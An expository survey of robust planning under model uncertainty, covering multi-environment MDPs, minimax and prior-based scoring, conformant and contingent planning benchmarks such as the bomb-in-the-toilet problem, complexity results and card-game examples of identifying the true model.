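# Robust planning against a set of candidate models

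## The problem and its vocabulary

Robust planning against a set of candidate models is the problem of finding a single plan that works in every world the planner considers possible. Researchers in automated planning, formal verification, statistics, economics and control engineering have all encountered it, mostly under different names. The planner may learn which world is real along the way, and sometimes must do so to succeed, but the plan is judged only by whether it succeeds.

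*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018), which dates back to 2014, gives a medical example. A single treatment guideline must serve two populations of patients who respond differently to the same steps of a cure, either because doctors cannot diagnose which population a patient belongs to or because writing and maintaining two guidelines would cost too much. The guideline can adapt to the patient's progress, and it must bring patients from either population to a good state with high probability. *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) adds the examples of a recommender system that faces several types of customer and a robot that must cross a maze whose layout comes from a short list.

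### Models, histories and policies

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard way to describe one such world. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a start state and a transition function δ. For each state s and action a, δ(s, a) is a probability distribution over the next state, and δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

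A history is the alternating sequence of states and actions from the start state to the present one. A policy π is a rule that gives, for every history, the next action or a probability for each possible next action. A policy that never randomises is deterministic. With a single known MDP and a simple goal, such as reaching a certain state, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, so the planner needs neither memory nor randomness. Memory and randomness become useful when there are several candidate models.

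A candidate model is a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions. In the basic setting, the candidates share their states, actions and start state and differ only in their transition functions δ₁, …, δₙ. One candidate is the true model throughout. The agent observes every state it enters but is not told which model is true. For a given goal, each policy π has a success probability pᵢ(π) in each model i, and the rest of the problem depends only on these n probabilities.

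### What an observation rules out

Write K for the consistent set, meaning the candidate models under which the history so far was possible. At the start K contains all of them. When the agent takes action a in state s and finds itself in s′, it keeps the models that gave this step a positive probability:

K′ = {i ∈ K : δᵢ(s, a)(s′) > 0}

Raskin gives a small example with two models in which one such update identifies the true model. From the start state, the only useful action leads to state t in model 1 and to state u in model 2. Both t and u lead to state v, where the agent must choose between actions a and b. In model 1, b reaches the goal and a leads to a dead end; in model 2, the outcomes are swapped. An agent that looked only at the current state would have to guess at v. If the agent remembers whether it came through t or u, K has already shrunk to {1} or {2} by the time it reaches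 v, so it can choose the right action and reach the goal in both models.

K never grows. If the true model is one of the n candidates, K also never becomes empty, so it can shrink at most n − 1 times. If the true model is not on the list, which is called misspecification, K may become empty. A wrong model may also remain in K because no observation happens to contradict it, which is harder to notice.

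The update is crude. Suppose a step has probability 0.99 in model 1 and 0.01 in model 2. Both models survive it. A Bayesian agent does something finer: it starts from a prior μ, which assigns a probability μ(i) to each model, and after each step it computes a posterior

μ′(i) = μ(i) δᵢ(s, a)(s′) / Σⱼ μ(j) δⱼ(s, a)(s′)

With a prior of 1/2 on each model, the step just described raises the posterior of model 1 to 0.99. If the prior gives every candidate some weight, a model's posterior drops to zero exactly when the model leaves K, so the two kinds of agent rule out the same models. An agent without a prior can still use the finer evidence, because K is only a summary of the history and the agent's policy can depend on the whole history, including how often each outcome has occurred.

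The agent may also have only partial information about the current state, as in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). Such an agent keeps a separate probability distribution over states for each model it has not ruled out, and it rules out a model when the latest observation was impossible under it.

### Two scores for the same policy

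There are two common ways to turn the n success probabilities of a policy into one score. One takes the worst of them, the other takes their average under a prior:

U(π) = minᵢ pᵢ(π)

B(π) = Σᵢ μ(i) pᵢ(π)

The universal value of the problem is the highest worst-case score that policies can reach or approach. The prior value is the highest average score for a given prior. A minimum never exceeds an average, so the universal value is at most the prior value for every prior. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) proved that the universal value equals the lowest prior value over all priors.

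In a small example from Raskin and Sankur, randomizing raises the best achievable worst-case score but not the best achievable average score. The agent makes one choice, a or b. In model 1, a reaches the goal and b fails; in model 2, the reverse is true. If the agent plays a with probability q, it succeeds with probability q in model 1 and 1 − q in model 2, so its worst-case score is the smaller of q and 1 − q. That score is 0 for either fixed choice and rises to 1/2 for a fair coin. If model 1 has prior probability m, the average score is mq + (1 − m)(1 − q). This is linear in q, so one of the two fixed choices is always at least as good as any coin.

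| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case | Average, m = 1/2 | Average, m = 9/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 9/10 |
| Always b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the uniform prior, the coin does not improve the average, because a fixed choice already scores 1/2. With m = 9/10, it lowers the average by 0.4. Brice and colleagues warn that good average performance under an arbitrary prior can hide poor behaviour in one candidate. The strategy in the top row of the table, for example, averages 9/10 but always fails in model 2. Whether this is a fault depends on where the 9/10 came from. Always playing a cures most patients if nine in ten really do belong to population 1, but the average means very little if someone entered 9/10 only because the software required a number.

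In the example, the outcome of action a leaves only one model in K, so the agent learns which model it is in, but by then it has nothing left to decide. The coin works only because the model is fixed before the coin lands. Nature is the customary name for an imagined opponent who picks the worst candidate model. If nature could pick after the toss, the coin would score 0, like every other option.

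The random choice with the best guarantee need not use the actions that are best in each model. Brice and colleagues take a similar one-step choice and add two actions, c and d, neither of which is best in either model. Choosing between a and b with a fair coin guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5, while choosing between c and d the same way guarantees 0.75. Brice and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with a deadline and n candidate models, some random choice among at most n deterministic policies can match whatever any policy guarantees across all the models.

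### Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure success

The literature has three grades of complete success. Success is sure if a single policy meets the goal on every run it can produce in every candidate model. It is almost-sure if a single policy meets the goal with probability 1 in every candidate model. It is limit-sure if, for every error level ε above zero, some policy meets the goal with probability at least 1 − ε in every candidate model.

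Someone who tosses a fair coin until it lands heads will almost surely stop, but not surely, because an endless run of tails is possible. Almost-sure and limit-sure differ only when there are several models, at least for the usual goals. In a single MDP, as Raskin and Sankur point out, an optimal policy always exists, so if policies can get arbitrarily close to probability 1, one of them attains it. With two models, the agent may be able to gather statistics for as long as it likes before it commits itself. A longer trial reduces the chance of choosing the wrong model but never eliminates it, so for every ε > 0 some policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, but no policy succeeds with probability 1.

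### Where the worst-case rule comes from

The rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case is called maximin, or minimax when one counts losses instead of gains. Abraham Wald introduced it to statistics. In his setting, a statistician sees some data and makes a decision. The loss depends on the decision and on the true distribution of the data, which the statistician knows only to belong to some class. According to the University of St Andrews biography of Wald, his first paper on the subject already contained both the principle of minimising the maximum risk and the notion of a least favourable prior, and opinions differ on how much the principle owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games. A least favourable prior is one that makes the best achievable average score as low as possible. In the a/b example it is the uniform prior, because the best average is the larger of m and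 1 − m, which is smallest when m = 1/2.

Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, used theorems about two-person games in which one side wins what the other loses to show that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. Treating nature as the opponent is a way to compute a guarantee and doesn't require believing that the world is hostile. Wald's 1950 book describes a minimax solution as generally reasonable when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

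That sentence reaches many readers through Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, who came at the rule from the other end. They began with a person's preferences among acts, where an act yields some outcome in each possible state of the world, and looked for conditions on those preferences under which the person must be following a worst-case rule. The theorem, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in a journal in 1989, is that a short list of conditions holds exactly when the person ranks each act f by

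J(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P ∈ C }

Here u is a utility function, E_P is the expectation under the distribution P, and C is a closed convex set of probability distributions, also called a credal set. If C has a single member, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If the states are the candidate models and C contains every distribution over them, the formula is the worst-case score, because an average is lowest when all the probability is on the worst model. A set between these two extremes represents partial information.

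Most of the conditions are routine (preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall). Two matter most here, as the a/b example shows. The classical theory's independence axiom says that mixing two acts in the same proportion with any third act never changes their ranking. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a and b, and each is mixed half and half with b. Mixing a with b gives the fair coin, while mixing b with itself gives b. The classical axiom therefore requires the agent to be indifferent between the coin and b, so hedging has no value. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for third acts that yield the same thing in every state, which allows the agent to prefer the coin to b. They also add a condition called uncertainty aversion, which says that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least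 as good as either.

Robust planning is often criticized as too pessimistic. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2011) think this criticism is overdone, because the minimax choice often coincides with the best Bayesian choice under a maximum-entropy prior, roughly the prior that assumes the least, and few people call that prior pessimistic. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't help when one far-fetched candidate model determines the policy. They themselves study a different problem, which is that updating a set of distributions in the obvious way can change which decision is optimal.

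### Reasons to withhold a prior

A Bayesian will ask why the agent does not simply pick a prior. The classic source for refusing to do so is *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), in which the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances is available, by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases where it is not. Knight thought the distribution is usually unavailable because the situation is too nearly unique to belong to any group. "Knightian uncertainty" refers to this distinction. Knight supports this refusal less than the phrase suggests, however, because he grants in the same passage that a person facing a single isolated case still puts an opinion into the form of a probability and treats it like any other, so the distinction makes no difference to conduct in such a case.

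Daniel Ellsberg's argument is sharper because it concerns choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler retell it with two urns of 100 balls, each ball red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability distribution fits these preferences. Preferring the bets on A implies that drawing black from B has a probability below 1/2, and so does drawing red, yet the two probabilities must add up to 1. A set of priors fits the preferences if bets are ranked by their worst-case expectation. If the share of black balls in B could be anything from 0 to 1, that expectation is $0 for each bet on B and $50 for each bet on A.

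In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) insisted that such choices are deliberate and orderly, and that many reasonable people do not wish to give them up when shown the axioms they break. This shows that a thoughtful person can decline to act on a single prior, but not that the person is right to, and committed Bayesians still regard the pattern as a mistake. In planning, the practical case for declining a single prior may be stronger. Brice and colleagues mention lists of models that come from experts who contradict one another. Such a list includes no frequencies, so a planner who assigns probabilities to the models has to defend those probabilities.

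### What to ask of each case

The word "robust" can refer to quite different guarantees, and four questions help distinguish them. The first is what the candidates are. They may form a short list, as above, or a continuum, such as every transition probability within some interval. In either case, the true world may or may not be among them.

Formulations differ in when nature chooses and what it knows when it does. In Raskin and Sankur's setting, nature picks one model before the first step and keeps it. In a robust MDP, nature picks afresh at every step from the distributions permitted for the current state and action. Raskin and Sankur object that the robust MDP gives overly pessimistic results when the world is fixed, because it makes no use of what the history reveals. Grünwald and Halpern similarly distinguish an opponent who picks a distribution before the agent's observation from one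 who picks after it, and the right decision can differ between the two.

An observation may rule out a candidate model or only make it less likely. If nature chooses a model again at every step, the observation may give the agent no information about the next choice.

A policy's guarantee may be one of the three grades of complete success, or a number such as the coin's 1/2. It may also be a bound on regret, the shortfall of the policy in a model against the best policy for that model. In the a/b example, regret is one minus the success probability, so ranking policies by worst-case regret gives the same order as maximin. The two rankings differ if we add a third model in which every policy fails. Every policy then has a worst-case score of 0, so maximin no longer prefers the coin to any other policy. But every policy has a regret of 0 in the third model, so the coin still has the lowest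 worst-case regret.

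## Plans that work in every possible world

The simplest robust planning problems involve no probabilities. The agent knows what each action does in each state but not which state it starts in, and it needs a plan that reaches the goal from every starting state it considers possible. If it also has no sensors, it cannot react to what happens, so its plan must be a fixed list of actions. *Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) named this problem conformant planning. A nurse who cannot tell whether an instrument is sterile solves a small case of it by sterilising the instrument anyway. The paper also mentions a patient who has one of several diseases when nobody can determine which. The doctor needs a course of drugs that covers every possible disease, and the drugs must not interact badly.

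### The bomb in the toilet

The standard test problem comes from a 1987 article by the AI researcher Drew McDermott. An agent has two packages and knows that one of them holds a bomb. It can disarm the bomb by dunking that package in a toilet, while dunking the other package does nothing. The agent can't tell the packages apart, so it should dunk both, in either order. This disarms the bomb, although the agent still doesn't know which package held it.

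If dunking a package clogs the toilet and a clogged toilet cannot take another package, no plan works, because the agent can dunk only one package and it is the wrong one in one of the two possible worlds. If the agent can also flush to clear the toilet, then dunking package 1, flushing, and dunking package 2 works in both worlds. For p packages and one toilet, the shortest plan has p dunks with a flush between consecutive dunks, for a total of 2p − 1 steps.

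### Search over sets of states

Bonet and Geffner (2000), in *Planning with Incomplete Information as Heuristic Search in Belief Space*, treat such problems as a search through sets of states. Write b for the set of states the agent could be in, which the literature calls a belief state. At the start, b contains every possible starting state. Let F(a, s) be the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action a in state s; for a deterministic action this set has one member. Taking a turns b into

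b_a = {s : s ∈ F(a, s′) for some s′ ∈ b}

The agent may take an action only if the action is possible in every state in b. It has reached the goal when every state in b is a goal state. A conformant plan is therefore a path from the starting set to a set that contains only goal states, and any ordinary method for finding paths can look for one. In the clogging problem with two packages, the path looks like this:

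| Step | State if the bomb is in package 1 | State if the bomb is in package 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | armed, toilet clear | armed, toilet clear |
| Dunk package 1 | disarmed, toilet clogged | armed, toilet clogged |
| Flush | disarmed, toilet clear | armed, toilet clear |
| Dunk package 2 | disarmed, toilet clogged | disarmed, toilet clogged |

The set has two members throughout. In other problems it shrinks even though the agent observes nothing. Suppose an agent is somewhere on a 20 × 20 grid, and moving against a wall leaves it where it is. If it moves left 19 times and down 19 times, it must be in the bottom left corner, so the set has shrunk from 400 states to one. But the agent has learned nothing about where it started, so if we count each starting square as a candidate model, the consistent set K still contains all 400.

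Bonet and Geffner's planner found this 38-step plan in 54 seconds with blind search and in 0.4 seconds with an estimate of the remaining distance. The estimate is the largest distance to the goal from any state in b, calculated as if the agent could see everything. An agent without sensors can never do better than that, so the estimate is never too high and the search still finds a shortest plan. The estimate did not help with the bomb problem, because an agent that could see the bomb would need only a step or two from any state, while a plan made without seeing it has to deal with all the packages.

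### Sensors turn the plan into a tree

Some problems have no conformant plan. In one of Bonet and Geffner's test problems, a patient may have any of several diseases, and medication cures the patient if it is the right one and kills the patient otherwise. The agent has to run tests first and let the results decide the treatment. Planning with sensors is known as contingent planning. If taking action a and arriving in state s produces the observation o(a, s), then after observing o the agent keeps only the states that fit:

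b_a^o = {s ∈ b_a : o(a, s) = o}

The planner cannot predict which observation it will receive, so the plan needs a continuation for each one. The plan is therefore a tree, and it succeeds if every branch ends in a set of goal states.

Sensors can also shorten a plan that would work without them. Suppose dunking clogs the toilet and the agent can test whether a package holds the bomb. It can test the packages one by one and dunk the one that tests positive. If all but the last test negative, it can dunk the last without testing it. With p packages, this takes at most p steps instead of 2p − 1, or 8 instead of 15 for eight packages. If every package is equally likely to hold the bomb, the average is (p² + 3p − 2)/(2p) steps, or about 5.4 for eight packages.

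The worst case and the average lead to two versions of the same equation. Let c(a) be the cost of action a and V(b) the lowest cost of reaching the goal from b. For an agent that cares about the worst case,

V(b) = min_a [c(a) + max_o V(b_a^o)]

When the agent has a prior, b is a probability distribution over states, and the maximum becomes an average over the possible observations, weighted by their probabilities. A finite problem has finitely many sets of states but infinitely many probability distributions over them, so Bonet and Geffner had to round the probabilities to make this version manageable.

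The game of Mastermind shows how answers split a set of candidates. One player chooses a secret sequence of colours, and the other tries to find it by guessing. Each answer gives the number of exact matches (right colour, right position) and near matches (right colour, wrong position). Bonet (2006), in *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning*, uses a version with three positions and three colours, numbered 0 to 2, so the starting set has 27 codes. The code never changes. The goal is to know the code, so it holds when only one code is left in the set.

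Suppose the first guess is (2,0,0) and the answer is two exact matches and no near ones. Six codes fit this answer. If the second guess is (2,1,0), its answer splits the six as follows:

| Answer to (2,1,0) | Codes that remain |
|---|---|
| 3 exact | (2,1,0) |
| 2 exact, 0 near | (2,2,0) |
| 1 exact, 0 near | (0,0,0) |
| 1 exact, 1 near | (1,0,0) and (2,0,2) |
| 1 exact, 2 near | (2,0,1) |

Four of the five answers identify the code, and the other requires a third guess. A complete plan has a table like this for every possible answer to the first guess, and the second guess may differ between tables.

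In static Mastermind, the guesser announces a fixed list of guesses in advance and sees the answers only at the end. Bonet gives the list (2,0,0), (2,1,0), (2,2,1), which identifies all 27 codes, and no shorter list does. The exact matches alone determine the second and third colours and whether the first colour is 2; if it isn't, the near matches show whether it is 0 or 1. Bonet counts this list as a conformant plan because the guesses never depend on the answers. A list is easier to store and carry out than a tree, but this one always takes three guesses, even when two would have been enough.

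### An unknown model as an unknown state

So far, the agent has known how the world works and been unsure only about its state. Uncertainty about the model fits the same scheme if we treat the model as a hidden part of the state. Take n deterministic candidate models with a common start state s₀, and write δᵢ(s, a) for the state that follows s under action a in model i. The enlarged problem has states (s, i). An action changes (s, i) into (δᵢ(s, a), i), so the second part never changes, and the agent never observes it directly. The starting set is

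b₀ = {(s₀, 1), …, (s₀, n)}

A policy that succeeds in every candidate model is now equivalent to a plan that succeeds from every starting state, and K is the set of numbers i that still appear in b. The same construction works for stochastic models, but the sets then record only what is possible, not how often it happens.

Several standard test problems have this form. Brafman and Hoffmann's *Conformant Planning via Heuristic Forward Search* includes a safe with an unknown combination, which the agent can be sure of opening only by trying every combination on the list. It also includes a maze with locks of unknown shape, where the robot may have to fetch several keys for one door. In both, the agent does not know what its actions will do, and the formal problem represents this as an unknown fact about the initial state.

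Brafman and Hoffmann's omelette problem shows what the encoding assumes. Breaking a bad egg into a bowl spoils the bowl. The version of their planner in the article could not handle actions with several possible outcomes, so they introduced a hidden fact that decides whether breaking an egg spoils the bowl. As they point out, this changes the problem, because the outcome is now the same for every egg. An agent that could look into the bowl would learn from one egg whether all the others were good, whereas it would learn nothing about them if each egg were good or bad independently. The encoding therefore suits a world where the same model holds throughout, but misrepresents one where the model is chosen again at every step.

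### How hard these problems are

A planning problem usually describes its states with a list of yes/no facts. With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible states and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states. Ten facts give 1,024 states, and the number of sets of those states has 309 digits.

Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, completed a classification of how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists:

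| What the agent observes | Deterministic actions | Nondeterministic actions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the problem description. Classical planning, with a known start and deterministic actions, is among the hardest problems in this class. EXPSPACE allows exponentially growing memory, and conformant planning is among its hardest problems. EXP and 2-EXP allow exponential and doubly exponential running time, and planning with nondeterministic actions and partial observation falls in 2-EXP. Rintanen traces the increases to two causes. When the agent cannot see the state, the planner has to search over sets of possible states, which raises the memory requirement exponentially. When the plan has to branch on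 unpredictable outcomes, the search becomes a game in which the planner chooses each action and the environment determines its outcome.

Rintanen's proof for conformant planning builds a planning problem whose plans must spell out, step by step, a computation that uses an exponentially long memory tape. The problem is too short to describe the whole tape, so it tracks a single cell, and the starting state leaves open which cell that is. A plan that misstates the contents of any cell fails in the world where that cell is tracked. The requirement that a plan work in every world therefore forces it to be correct about the whole tape.

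The entry for partial observation and deterministic actions covers the fixed hidden model, which is easier than the general case. With deterministic actions, each starting state follows exactly one branch of the plan, so the sets of possible states on different branches never contain more states in total than the starting set. With n candidate models and a known start state, the plan has at most n branches at any one time, however long it runs. If actions have unpredictable outcomes, the sets can grow again after each observation, and this limit no longer holds.

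Probabilities can make the question even harder. Suppose an agent without sensors has probabilities for the starting states and outcomes, and wants to know whether some plan succeeds with probability at least c. Rintanen reports that no algorithm can answer this in all cases for any fixed c strictly between 0 and 1. An algorithm exists for c = 1, because the exact probabilities no longer matter and the planner only has to know which states are possible. Requiring success with probability 1 therefore has a computational advantage, but that doesn't establish whether it is the right requirement.

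### Planners that cope with large sets

These are worst-case results, and many problems have structure that a planner can use. Smith and Weld's Conformant Graphplan extended Graphplan, a planner for classical problems. Graphplan builds a layered graph of the facts that could hold after each step, marks pairs that cannot both hold, and searches backwards from the goal. Conformant Graphplan builds one such graph for each possible world and searches all of them at the same time.

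The agent cannot confine an action to one world. If the planner chooses to dunk package 1 to disarm the bomb in world 1, the agent also dunks package 1 in world 2, where this only clogs the toilet. The planner therefore has to check every chosen action for side effects in the other worlds and prevent the harmful ones. It also checks for conflicts between worlds while building the graphs, which saves much of the later search. With one toilet and five packages, it found the nine-step plan in 0.21 seconds. It took 119 seconds without the early check for conflicts, and an earlier planner, UDTPOP, took 149. With six packages, the full planner took 0.94 seconds, while UDTPOP found no plan within five minutes.

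The planner slowed down as the number of possible worlds grew. Smith and Weld added unknown facts that had nothing to do with the bomb, each of which doubled the number of worlds. With six packages, adding one such fact raised the planning time from 0.94 to 38 seconds, and after adding two, the planner no longer found a plan in time. Symmetry also slowed it down, because seven packages can go into the toilet in 5,040 different orders and the planner searched through them.

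Palacios and Geffner (2009), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, avoid listing the worlds by translating a conformant problem into a classical one whose facts are conditional on the initial state. In their example, a robot has to bring an object to location 3, and the object is at location 1 or location 2. The robot can try to pick the object up at a location, but if it is already holding the object, the same action puts the object down there. The plan "pick up at 1, drop at 3, pick up at 2, drop at 3" works. After the first two actions, the statement "if the object started at 1, it is at 3" is true, and after the last two, so is "if the object started at 2, it is at 3". A special merge action then combines the two statements into "the object is at 3", because the object must have started at one of the two places. Without the first drop, the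 plan fails if the object started at 1, because the second pick-up leaves it at location 2 and the final drop does nothing.

With one condition for each possible start, the translation would still be exponentially large. Palacios and Geffner showed that far fewer conditions are often enough. One of their examples amounts to a lamp with m switches, at least one of which works, and pressing any working switch lights the lamp. There are 2ᵐ − 1 possible starting states. But a plan that lights the lamp in each of the m states with exactly one working switch also lights it in all the others, so the planner needs to consider only those m states. With 20 switches, that means 20 states instead of more than a million. The size of the translation is exponential only in a number they call the conformant width, which measures how many separate uncertainties bear on a single goal or precondition. The width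 is 1 for most of the standard test problems, including the bomb.

Their planner, T0, passed the translated problems to an ordinary classical planner. It took 0.5 seconds to find a 199-step plan for the clogging problem with 100 packages and one toilet. Brafman and Hoffmann's planner, Conformant-FF, took 56.7 seconds. Conformant-FF stores only the starting set and the actions so far, and uses a logic solver to check which facts now hold in every world. For a safe with 100 combinations, T0 took 2.5 seconds and Conformant-FF took 1,252. T0 did badly where many uncertainties interact. One such problem is to find a sequence of compare-and-swap operations that sorts a set of inputs whatever their starting order. T0 needed 77 seconds for nine inputs and ran out of memory at ten, while two planners that store sets of states as compact diagrams handled eleven in about 0.1 seconds. The standard test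 problems probably make the method look better than it is, since so many of them have width 1.

A planner can also look for the worlds that matter as it plans. Grastien and Scala's *CPCES* makes a plan for a small sample of starting states, then searches for a starting state where the plan fails. It adds that state to the sample and plans again, until no such state exists or the problem turns out to have no solution.

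### Where such planners stand in 2025 and 2026

Conformant planners are still improving. In *Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning*, Fang and colleagues (2025) improved a method that drafts a plan, checks it, and completes it by inserting actions. Their version solved 989 test problems, compared with 784 for the best competing planner. The planner in *FONDANT* (2026) handles nondeterministic problems in which the agent sees the whole state. It settled all 222 problems in its main test set, taking at most 12.2 seconds on each.

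Robotics is one source of new uses. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) reports conformant and contingent planners that compute movements for a seven-jointed arm whose motions are imprecise. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) uses contingent planning as its starting point for maintenance work on the Moon, and distinguishes offline from online planners. Offline planners construct the whole tree before the robot moves. Online planners guess the unknown facts, make an ordinary plan, and replan when an observation contradicts a guess. Online planning needs much less computation, but it gives up the guarantee wherever a wrong guess can do irreversible harm, as it would with the medication that kills.

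In other recent work, the set of possible states comes from an AI model. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, a 2026 paper on planning from images, uses a model trained on images and text to estimate how likely each relevant fact is to be true. An algorithm then collects the most likely starting states and passes this set to a conformant planner. The paper proves that the set contains the true state if the errors in the estimates meet a certain condition. Otherwise, the true state may be missing, and a robot that carries out a fixed list of actions without sensors cannot detect this.

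## Finding out which card deck one holds

Conformant and contingent planners track what is possible and mostly ignore how likely it is. In 2014, Raskin and Sankur introduced the multiple-environment MDP (MEMDP), which includes these probabilities. An MEMDP is a list of n MDPs that share a finite set of states S and a finite set of actions A. One of these MDPs is the true environment throughout, and the agent is not told which.

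*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gives the examples of an attacker guessing a fixed password and a robot that does not know where an obstacle is. Raskin adds the example of a controller that faces one of several known opponents. If each opponent follows a fixed random strategy with finite memory, each one yields a candidate model, and a policy that succeeds in all the models beats every one of these opponents.

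How well an agent can do depends on what it can learn from its observations about the true model. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) explain this with two card games in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*.

### A missing card

Someone removes one card from a standard deck of 52. The agent can sample, meaning it sees the top card and the dealer then shuffles it back into the deck. The agent can also name a card, which ends the game. It wins if it names the missing card, and loses if it names another card or never names one. There are 52 candidate models, one for each card that may be missing.

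Seeing the queen of hearts rules out the model in which that card is missing, so the consistent set K shrinks from 52 models to 51. Each card the agent sees for the first time removes another model, and repeats leave K unchanged. The winning policy samples until 51 different cards have appeared, then names the missing card.

When the agent has seen j different cards, the next draw shows a new one with probability (51 − j)/51, so the average wait for a new card is 51/(51 − j) draws. Adding these waits gives the average length of the game:

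51 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/51) ≈ 230 draws

The last new card alone takes 51 draws on average. After 500 draws, the probability that the agent is still waiting is below 0.3%. This probability never reaches zero, because the same few cards could keep coming up for ever, so the policy wins almost surely rather than surely.

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) works through a smaller version with three cards, one of which is removed at random. The winning policy is to draw until two different cards have appeared, then name the third. This takes three draws on average.

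The agent never uses the fact that each card comes up with probability 1/51. Chatterjee and colleagues show that, in general, whether almost-sure success is possible depends only on which transitions can occur in each model, not on their probabilities. A shuffle that favoured some cards would make the game longer, but the same policy would still win with probability 1 as long as every card in the deck had some fixed minimum chance of coming up.

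### Recursion on the consistent set

A transition is revealing if it is possible in some candidate models and impossible in others. Drawing a card for the first time is revealing because it is impossible in exactly one of the remaining models.

To plan with such transitions, we can pair the state s with the consistent set K and update both at every step. With n models there are up to |S| · 2ⁿ pairs (s, K). For n = 52, 2ⁿ is about 4.5 quadrillion, so building all the pairs is often infeasible.

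The product has a simple structure because K never grows. If we group the pairs into layers by their K, an agent that leaves a layer can never return to it, and a run passes through at most n layers. Each layer contains at most one copy of each state.

Chatterjee et al. and van der Vegt et al. both use this shape in a recursive algorithm. To solve the problem for a set K, the algorithm goes through every revealing transition, each of which leads to some state s′ with a smaller set K′. It solves the problem that starts in s′ with only the models in K′. If that problem has a solution, the algorithm redirects the transition to a winning end state, and otherwise to a losing one. This leaves a single layer in which every revealing transition ends the run. If K contains only one model, the problem is an ordinary MDP.

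Van der Vegt and colleagues illustrate this with three models and two questions that the agent can ask. The world answers each question by switching to another state or staying put, and the agent wins by naming the true model:

| Model | Response to question 1 | Response to question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | switch | switch |
| 2 | stay | switch |
| 3 | stay | stay |

Question 1 narrows {1, 2, 3} to {1} or {2, 3}. Question 2 then narrows {2, 3} to {2} or {3}. An agent left with one model can name it, so the problem is solvable for {2, 3}, and therefore for {1, 2, 3}.

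The recursion saves memory because the computer can solve the smaller problems one at a time and keep only the answers. It never has more than n nested problems in memory, each of polynomial size, so the total memory is polynomial. This takes more time because the computer may have to solve a problem again after erasing its solution. Chatterjee and colleagues also describe a version that stores the answers for every subset of models. Its running time is proportional to |S|⁴ · |A| · n · 2ⁿ, which is polynomial in the size of the problem if n is fixed.

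### Taking turns between plans

Raskin describes the product of state and consistent set as a standard MDP. Solving a single layer as a standard MDP is harmless if the problem has no loops, but can give the wrong answer if it does. Suppose action a, taken in state s, reaches the goal with probability 1/2 in model 1 and otherwise stays in s, while in model 2 it always stays in s. If we merge the two models into one MDP that allows every outcome either model allows, repeating a reaches the goal with probability 1 in the merged MDP, but never in model 2.

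The opposite mistake is to let nature choose a new model at every step. Suppose there is also an action b that always stays in s in model 1, but in model 2 reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays in s. An agent that alternates between a and b eventually reaches the goal with probability 1 in both models. But if nature could choose the model at each step, it would choose model 2 whenever the agent takes a and model 1 whenever the agent takes b, and the agent would stay in s forever.

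Chatterjee and colleagues give a criterion that avoids both mistakes. After dealing with the revealing transitions, they look for a set of states W such that each model has its own policy that succeeds with probability 1 from every state in W without ever leaving W. If such a set exists, a single policy succeeds from W in all the models. It follows the policy for model 1 for |W| steps, then the policy for model 2 for |W| steps, and so on in rotation.

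To see why this works for a goal state, suppose model 2 is true. Each time the agent runs model 2's policy, it has at least a fixed positive chance of reaching the goal, so the probability of failing every time is zero. Running the other policies takes extra time but does no lasting harm, because they keep the agent inside W. For two models, Raskin and Sankur also give a version that needs no memory, in which the agent chooses between the two policies at random at every step.

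### A duplicated card

In the second card game, someone adds a duplicate of one card to a full deck, and the agent has to name the duplicated card. The deck now has 53 cards, and every card can come up in all 52 models. No draw is revealing, so K still contains all 52 models however long the agent samples. The agent has to use the counts of each card drawn, because the duplicated card comes up with probability 2/53 and every other card with probability 1/53.

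Bordais and Raskin use a simpler deck with two types of card. In model 1, a draw shows type 1 with probability 2/3 and type 2 with probability 1/3, and in model 2 these probabilities are swapped. The agent draws n times and names the type it has seen more often.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that this guess is wrong. For n independent draws that each show type 1 with probability p, the number of type 1 cards falls short of its average np by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/n). In model 1 the average is 2n/3. The agent can guess wrong only if the count is n/2 or less, which is a shortfall of at least n/6. Therefore

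P(wrong guess) ≤ exp(−2(n/6)²/n) = exp(−n/18)

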